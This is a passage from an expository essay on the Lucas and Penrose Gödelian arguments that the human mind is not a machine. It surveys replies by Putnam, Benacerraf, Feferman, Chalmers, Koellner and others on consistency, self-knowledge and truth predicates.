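But we should expect this ignorance if mechanism is true. If a consistent T matches Lucas, he cannot prove Con(T), and neither can a mechanist who can prove no more than Lucas can. Wang had objected that no general procedure decides whether a system is consistent, and Lucas answered that we can sometimes tell. That is true of simple systems, but a system that matches a mathematician is unlikely to be simple.

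A mechanist who says no without a proof is giving an opinion. Lucas accepts that T's consistency then rests "on the word of the mechanist", but this means his own belief in G(T) does too. Earlier in the same lecture he had said that other mathematicians could help him with a Gödel sentence because its truth, unlike that of contingent statements, would not depend on their testimony, but here it does. The comparison is also unfair, since Lucas has the mechanist's answer and T does not. If an engineer adds Con(T) to T as an axiom, the new machine proves G(T) at once. Lucas would say that this is a different machine, but then he too is a different reasoner once he has accepted the mechanist's answer. Krajewski adds that a program could conduct the whole interrogation, because Lucas's response to either answer follows a simple rule.

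Benacerraf's mechanist says only that Lucas is some machine, without specifying which. Lucas calls this claim empty because the mechanist, when asked which machine, can only reply that it is Lucas himself. But the claim has content. No program lists exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so the claim would be false if human reason could settle every arithmetical problem, as Gödel believed. Raatikainen notes that someone might hold the claim for general theoretical or empirical reasons, without having a particular system in mind.

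Lucas also accuses this mechanist of omega-inconsistency. A system is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some natural number has a property, but also proves of each particular number that it lacks that property. Such a system can be consistent, but its theorems cannot all be true of the natural numbers. One example is U, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. U proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction, but also proves of each particular number that it does not.

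According to Lucas, the mechanist says that some program represents him, although for each particular program there is an argument that it does not. But Benacerraf's derivation shows only that Lucas cannot know, for any given program, the facts that would identify it as his own. One of the programs may still be his. To rule this out, Lucas says that he could check the mechanist's claim if the mechanist named the right program, and would then know that it was true. The mechanist denies this, and the coherence results of Reinhardt and Carlson show that the denial involves no contradiction.

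### Putnam's five steps

In a discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 7 October 1967, Putnam set out Lucas's argument in five steps, which Lucas printed in his 1968 paper. In the terms used here, they are:

1. If T is inconsistent, T does not match me.
2. I see that if T is consistent, G(T) is true.
3. If T is consistent, I see that G(T) is true.
4. If T is consistent, T does not prove G(T).
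5. So if T is consistent, T does not match me.

Steps 1 and 5 together imply that T does not match me in either case. Putnam objected that step 3 does not follow from step 2. Ann can see that if a closed box contains a spider, it contains an animal. Suppose it does contain a spider. Ann may still not see that it contains an animal, because she may not know about the spider. To get from step 2 to step 3, Lucas needs another premise:

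- 2a. If T is consistent, I see that T is consistent.

Steps 2 and 2a together imply step 3. Step 3 also implies 2a, because anyone who understands Gödel's proof sees that if G(T) is true, T does not prove G(T) and so is consistent. Step 3 is therefore as strong an assumption as 2a, the step rejected in the unknown-consistency version of the reply.

Raatikainen argues that 2a, as a claim about every system, would give people astonishing powers. The argument can be illustrated with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We can add the conjecture as an axiom to a weak system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, a calculation in the system verifies a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the enlarged system is consistent. Someone who could see that every consistent system is consistent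 could therefore see the truth of every true statement that, like Goldbach's, would have a checkable counterexample if it were false. New Foundations is a case in which step 2 held without step 3. In 1968 the system was consistent, and Lucas knew that its Gödel sentence was true if the system was consistent, but he did not see that the sentence was true.

Lucas calls Putnam's objection "fair, put from the third-personal point of view". Putnam can say, "T is consistent, but Lucas cannot see that G(T) is true," but Lucas cannot say this of himself, because saying that T is consistent grants the premise from which G(T) follows. He can say only that T may be consistent although he cannot see that G(T) is true. He then considers the two possibilities separately. When he assumes that T is consistent, he is entitled to use that assumption, and he thinks he would contradict himself by denying that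 he could see that G(T) is true.

Lucas is right that he cannot sensibly assert this about himself, but it may still be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore made the same point about "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which nobody can sensibly assert but which is often true of people. The argument from assumptions fails for a related reason. If Lucas assumes that T is consistent, he can conclude G(T), but not "I see that G(T) is true", because he has only assumed the premise. If assuming a sentence counted as seeing that it is true, Lucas could assume any sentence A, conclude "I see that A", and so prove "if A, then I see that A" for every A, which would make him omniscient. T can also derive G(T) from the same assumption.

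### A uniform method for beating every machine

Lucas says that he can repeat his argument against any machine, but Krajewski proved that nobody can do this by a uniform method without falling into inconsistency. The method he considers assigns sentences of arithmetic to numbered Turing machines. He assumes that a program can compute the method, that the method assigns a sentence to every machine whose arithmetical output is consistent, and that none of those machines prints the sentence assigned to it. The sentences need not be Gödel sentences, or even true. It follows that the set of all the assigned sentences is inconsistent. Because a program can compute the method, some machine prints exactly this set. If the set were consistent, the method would assign that machine a sentence it does not print, which is impossible because the machine prints every assigned sentence. Lucas denies that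 he uses such a method. He describes "a certain style of arguing" that people can learn and adapt to new cases, although nobody has specified it precisely enough to program. For example, when the existing names for ordinals run out, he expects to invent new ones by ingenuity, without a rule. He therefore rejects the theorem's assumption that a program can compute what he does. Krajewski replies that Lucas is then assuming that people have an ability no machine has, which his argument was supposed to prove.

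## Does Penrose's version escape the objection?

Penrose gives two arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the first, he tries to rule out the possibility that mathematicians follow a program they cannot know to be sound. In the second, he derives the soundness of T from the assumption that T matches the mathematician, so nobody has to inspect T. The second argument is harder to answer, but most of the book's early reviewers overlooked it.

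### The knowably sound algorithm

Penrose's version of Gödel's theorem concerns programs that detect when a computation will run forever. Let V be such a program. Given the number q of a program and an input n, V halts only if program q never halts on n. On the pair (n, n), V's behaviour depends only on n, so some program in the numbering, say program k, does the same computation on the single input n. If V halted on the pair (k, k), program k would therefore halt on k. But V halts on that pair only if program k never halts on k. So V does not halt on (k, k), and program k does not halt on k. Anyone who knows that V makes no mistakes can see that program k runs forever on k, but V never halts to indicate this.

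Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never halts. Con(T) is a P-sentence because it is the statement that a search for a contradiction in T never ends. The logician Solomon Feferman pointed out in his 1995 review, *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, that T is sound for P-sentences if and only if it is consistent. If T proves that a computation never halts but the computation does halt, T can also prove by calculation that it halts, so T is inconsistent. Knowing that T is sound for P-sentences is therefore the same as knowing premise 3b, that T is consistent.

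Feferman also corrected Penrose's logic. Penrose had mistaken the statement that a system is omega-consistent for a P-sentence and had used "sound" in two senses. He had also wrongly assumed that adding G(T) to a consistent T always gives a consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. He did not think these errors alone undermined Penrose's case, since Penrose could correct them and restate it. Feferman still found the case unpersuasive, although he too thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible.

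Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, equates this with a conditional that Gödel had already stated: if people can know that a formal system is correct, that system does not prove everything they can prove. A mechanist can accept the conditional and say that mathematicians use either an unsound algorithm or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose (1996), replying to his critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, grants that these are "logical possibilities" but doubts that they are plausible.

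### Programs too long to survey

Penrose divides the programs that mathematicians might unknowingly follow into those simple enough to grasp consciously and those too complex for anyone to write down. He pictures a simple program as a set of axioms and rules. He argues that mathematicians could see that the axioms were true, and that it would be strange if a rule they could not justify always led "somewhat miraculously" to results they could justify. He rejects the complex kind because, if human mathematics depended on such a program, nobody could build an intelligent machine.

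In *Shadows of the mind*, a review first printed in the *New York Times*, Putnam (1995) objects that this leaves out a program that people could write down but not understand, such as one as long as the New York telephone book. Mathematicians might know that each rule they consciously rely on is sound, and the program might generate exactly those rules, without anyone being able to tell this from the code. Turning the program into a formal system does not help, because the system's rule could be to run the program and write down whatever it prints. Putnam adds that whether anyone could build such a machine in practice is irrelevant to whether a program could match us in principle.

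Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, similarly argues that a simulation of a whole brain would not come divided into axioms and rules, and that a formal system with the same output might have rules about as complicated as the brain itself.

Even a short system's consistency can be hard to assess. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so the system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Penrose could fairly reply that mathematicians would not have relied on an unproved axiom like this one, but that helps him only if people can identify the axioms and rules they rely on, which Putnam and Chalmers doubt.

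In his 1996 reply, Penrose asks where such a program could have come from. It would have to handle mathematics far beyond standard set theory, and that ability made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. He finds it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he thinks is not computational. But a mechanist can agree that selection favoured a general ability and say that this ability is itself a program.

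Penrose says that if engineers built a mathematical robot instead, its final program might be unimaginably complicated, but the procedures for building and training it would be knowable. This answers part of Putnam's objection, since someone who knows the procedures could in principle work out a description of the program. But it does not show that the robot's mathematics is consistent, because a person can understand a training procedure perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the resulting robot will ever contradict itself.

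### Errors that people can correct

The other possibility is that mathematicians follow an unsound program. Penrose replies that their errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with an ideal, the P-sentences that mathematicians could in principle perceive to be true beyond doubt. He calls such assertions unassailable and marks them with a star. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, had cited Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose counts this error as correctable and points out that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the successful 1976 proof.

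Putnam answers that a program that simulates mathematicians who change their minds must also be able to retract its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Savelyev's later result qualifies this, because it sets a similar limit on the statements that such a program never retracts, provided that those statements are 1-consistent. Putnam also objects to the appeal to an idealised mathematician, who represents a standard of how people ought to reason. He argues that a standard that no program captures is "hardly a problem for physics".

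Penrose also argues that, for a finite set of a robot's assertions, it would take a "conspiracy" for no computational procedure to be able to remove all the mistakes. Some program could certainly remove them, since a program can contain a list of finitely many mistakes. But it may be that nobody can tell which program has the right list, so we still might not know whether the remaining assertions are consistent.

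Penrose also warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. Feferman's review suggests otherwise, because all the mathematics science uses can apparently be carried out in a system that logicians can justify on the basis of Peano arithmetic. A contradiction that arose only in much stronger systems would not affect that mathematics.

Chalmers nevertheless grants Penrose that people's underlying mathematical competence is sound, even though they make errors. He argues that if unsoundness were the only way to avoid Penrose's conclusion, people would have arithmetical abilities that no sound formal system could duplicate, which he finds implausible. Penrose's second argument therefore has to be judged on other grounds.

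### The second argument

Suppose that Ann, the mathematician of Benacerraf's derivation, has T's program. "I am T" is her shorthand for saying that T captures everything she can establish with certainty. In the terms used here, she reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am T.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so T is sound.
3. Let T′ be T with "I am T" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, so T′ is sound too.
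4. So G(T′) is true, and T′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am T, then G(T′) is true. On my supposition T proves whatever I can establish, so T proves this conditional.
6. T′ contains T and has "I am T" as an axiom. So T′ proves G(T′), which contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not T.

Ann could apply this reasoning to any system T, however long, because she never has to judge T by reading it. The assumption of soundness now applies to her instead of to T.

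Chalmers took the argument to show only that Ann cannot know that she is T. He thought even that would be a strong result, because it would prevent people from discovering empirically which system they are. Penrose replied that Ann needs only to suppose that she is T, not know it, and that therefore no knowable system can match her.

The difference matters because epistemic arithmetic with truth refutes the claim that Ann knows that she is T, but not the claim that she is T. Penrose must therefore be using a principle that this theory lacks.

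### Can Ann be certain that she is sound?

Chalmers came to suspect step 2. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the book's reviewers, he argues that certainty of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction for any reasoner, mechanical or not. Let "believes" mean "believes with mathematical certainty", and suppose that Ann knows Peano arithmetic. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

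- If Ann can establish a sentence, she can establish that she believes it.
- She can establish that she believes whatever follows from her beliefs by a single logical step.
- She can establish that when she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She can establish that she does not believe 0 = 1.

Gödel's method supplies a sentence D that is true exactly if Ann does not believe D. Trouble follows quickly.

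1. Suppose Ann believes D. Then she believes that she believes D. But she also infers from D that she does not believe D. So she believes a contradiction, and with it 0 = 1.
2. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she can establish that if she believes D, she believes 0 = 1.
3. By the last assumption, she can establish that she does not believe 0 = 1. So she can establish that she does not believe D.
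4. This is what D amounts to, so she can establish D. By the first assumption, she can then establish that she believes D, which contradicts step 3.

Benacerraf had reached a similar contradiction from the principle that whatever Ann proves is true. Chalmers assumes only that she is certain of her consistency. He concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but cannot be certain of it.

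That conclusion may be too strong. In epistemic arithmetic, the knower knows that she is consistent, and no contradiction follows. Chalmers treats "Ann believes" as a predicate of code numbers, which lets Gödel's method produce D. Epistemic arithmetic expresses knowledge with an operator instead of such a predicate, so D never arises. Koellner notes that under fairly general conditions, theories that express absolute provability (what an idealised human mind can prove) by a predicate are inconsistent. One can therefore keep Ann's certainty and attribute the contradiction to the predicate.

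But the operator alone does not let Penrose state his argument. With it, we can state for each sentence A that if Ann knows A, then A. To say in a single sentence that everything she knows is true, we also need a truth predicate. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument make general claims of this sort about T and T′.

In a 2025 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty using the Knower Paradox, which arises from a sentence like D with "know" in place of "believe". He objects that the Gödelian argument naively assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes.

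### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

Penrose calls Chalmers's conclusion "far too drastic" and says that a reasoner can trust itself as long as it makes only a restricted kind of assertion. He describes a reasoner B that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. Its only other assertions are about whether particular P-sentences are true or false. B may also reflect, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. The sentence D, "B does not assert D", causes no contradiction here. Because no program can list B's assertions, D is not a claim that some computation never halts, so B never has to assert it. Penrose compares this with set theory, where one can reason safely about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

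B shows that a limited form of self-trust is consistent, but the second argument requires more. In step 5 Ann establishes a conditional that contains "I am T", which is not a P-sentence, and B never asserts anything of that kind. If T has to match only Ann's P-sentences, T need not prove the conditional, and step 6 fails. If T also has to match what she establishes about herself, she must trust those conclusions too, and B does not show that this broader trust is consistent.

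### Truth about sentences that mention truth

In 2003 Shapiro presented Penrose with a dilemma of this kind. Penrose's second argument seems to use predicates for truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, including sentences that contain them. If the predicates are unrestricted, the premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or depend on assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

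Epistemic arithmetic with truth avoids the problem by applying "true" only to sentences that do not contain the word. Gödel had hoped for more than this restriction, and told Wang that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this hope with a theory called DTK, in which both truth and absolute provability apply to sentences that mention them. DTK builds on Feferman's theory of truth, which separates determinate sentences, for which the ordinary laws of truth hold, from indeterminate ones such as "this sentence is not true". Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, that Penrose's argument is invalid there, and that DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction. These independence results still hold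 under stronger principles about provability, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) defend two steps that Koellner rejects. One passes from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and the other from a sentence to the claim that it is known. Koellner considers both steps illegitimate because he holds that the sentences in question are indeterminate. Corradini and Galvan respond by interpreting the sentences as being about arithmetical formulas only. But they grant that the argument then yields less: if a system derives every arithmetical truth that people know, people also know some non-arithmetical truth that it does not derive. This does little harm to the mechanist, who needs the system to match people only in arithmetic.

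In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reaches a similar verdict by different reasoning. He shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. He also constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but judges that argument intuitively implausible.

### Oracle machines

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also consult a source of answers that no program could compute. Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 doctoral thesis, as Copeland recounts in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. With an oracle that identifies which ordinary programs halt, such a machine can list every true P-sentence. But it cannot correctly determine whether a machine with the same oracle halts in every case, by the proof given above for V.

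Penrose acknowledges this in his 1996 version of the second argument, where he says that the system need not be computational and the reasoning applies to any system for which one can construct a Gödel sentence. So if the argument works, it also shows that Ann is not an oracle machine of this kind, or one with a stronger oracle.

This is awkward for Penrose's larger project. He wants a new physics in which brain processes do something no computer can simulate. If that physics gave mathematicians the abilities of a particular oracle machine, his argument would count against it as much as against a computer. He can accept this and say that the mind surpasses all such machines. But then the argument does not show that computation in particular is the problem with mechanism, which gives some support to Chalmers's suspicion that the contradiction has another source.

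### Feferman's open-ended axioms

In his 1995 review, Feferman distinguished how mathematicians find proofs from what they can prove. They find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by generating all possible proofs in order, and a machine could check a proof only after they have found it. Feferman agreed with Penrose that the way people actually do mathematics is not mechanical, but he did not think Gödel's theorems showed that no machine could match their results.

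In *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman (2009) proposed a position between mechanism and its denial, which he called a modified formalist-mechanist thesis. On this view, mathematics rests on open-ended axiom schemes. Peano arithmetic limits induction to properties that its own language can express, whereas Feferman's scheme states induction once for any definite property, including those that can be expressed only in languages not yet developed.

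If mathematicians who accept this scheme add the concept of truth for sentences of Peano arithmetic, along with its usual laws, they can apply induction to the property "every theorem with a proof of at most n lines is true". It follows that all the theorems are true, and so Peano arithmetic is consistent. The mathematicians have proved Con(T) for their old system using a new concept and the same principle of induction. On this view, a few fixed schemes constrain mathematical thought but do not determine which concepts people will use them with.

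This describes mathematical practice better than a single formal system does, but it does not refute mechanism in Lucas's sense. Some program might determine which concepts people would eventually accept and which laws they would adopt for them. Its output, together with the schemes, would give a single system T that proves everything they could prove, and they would again need to know that T is consistent.
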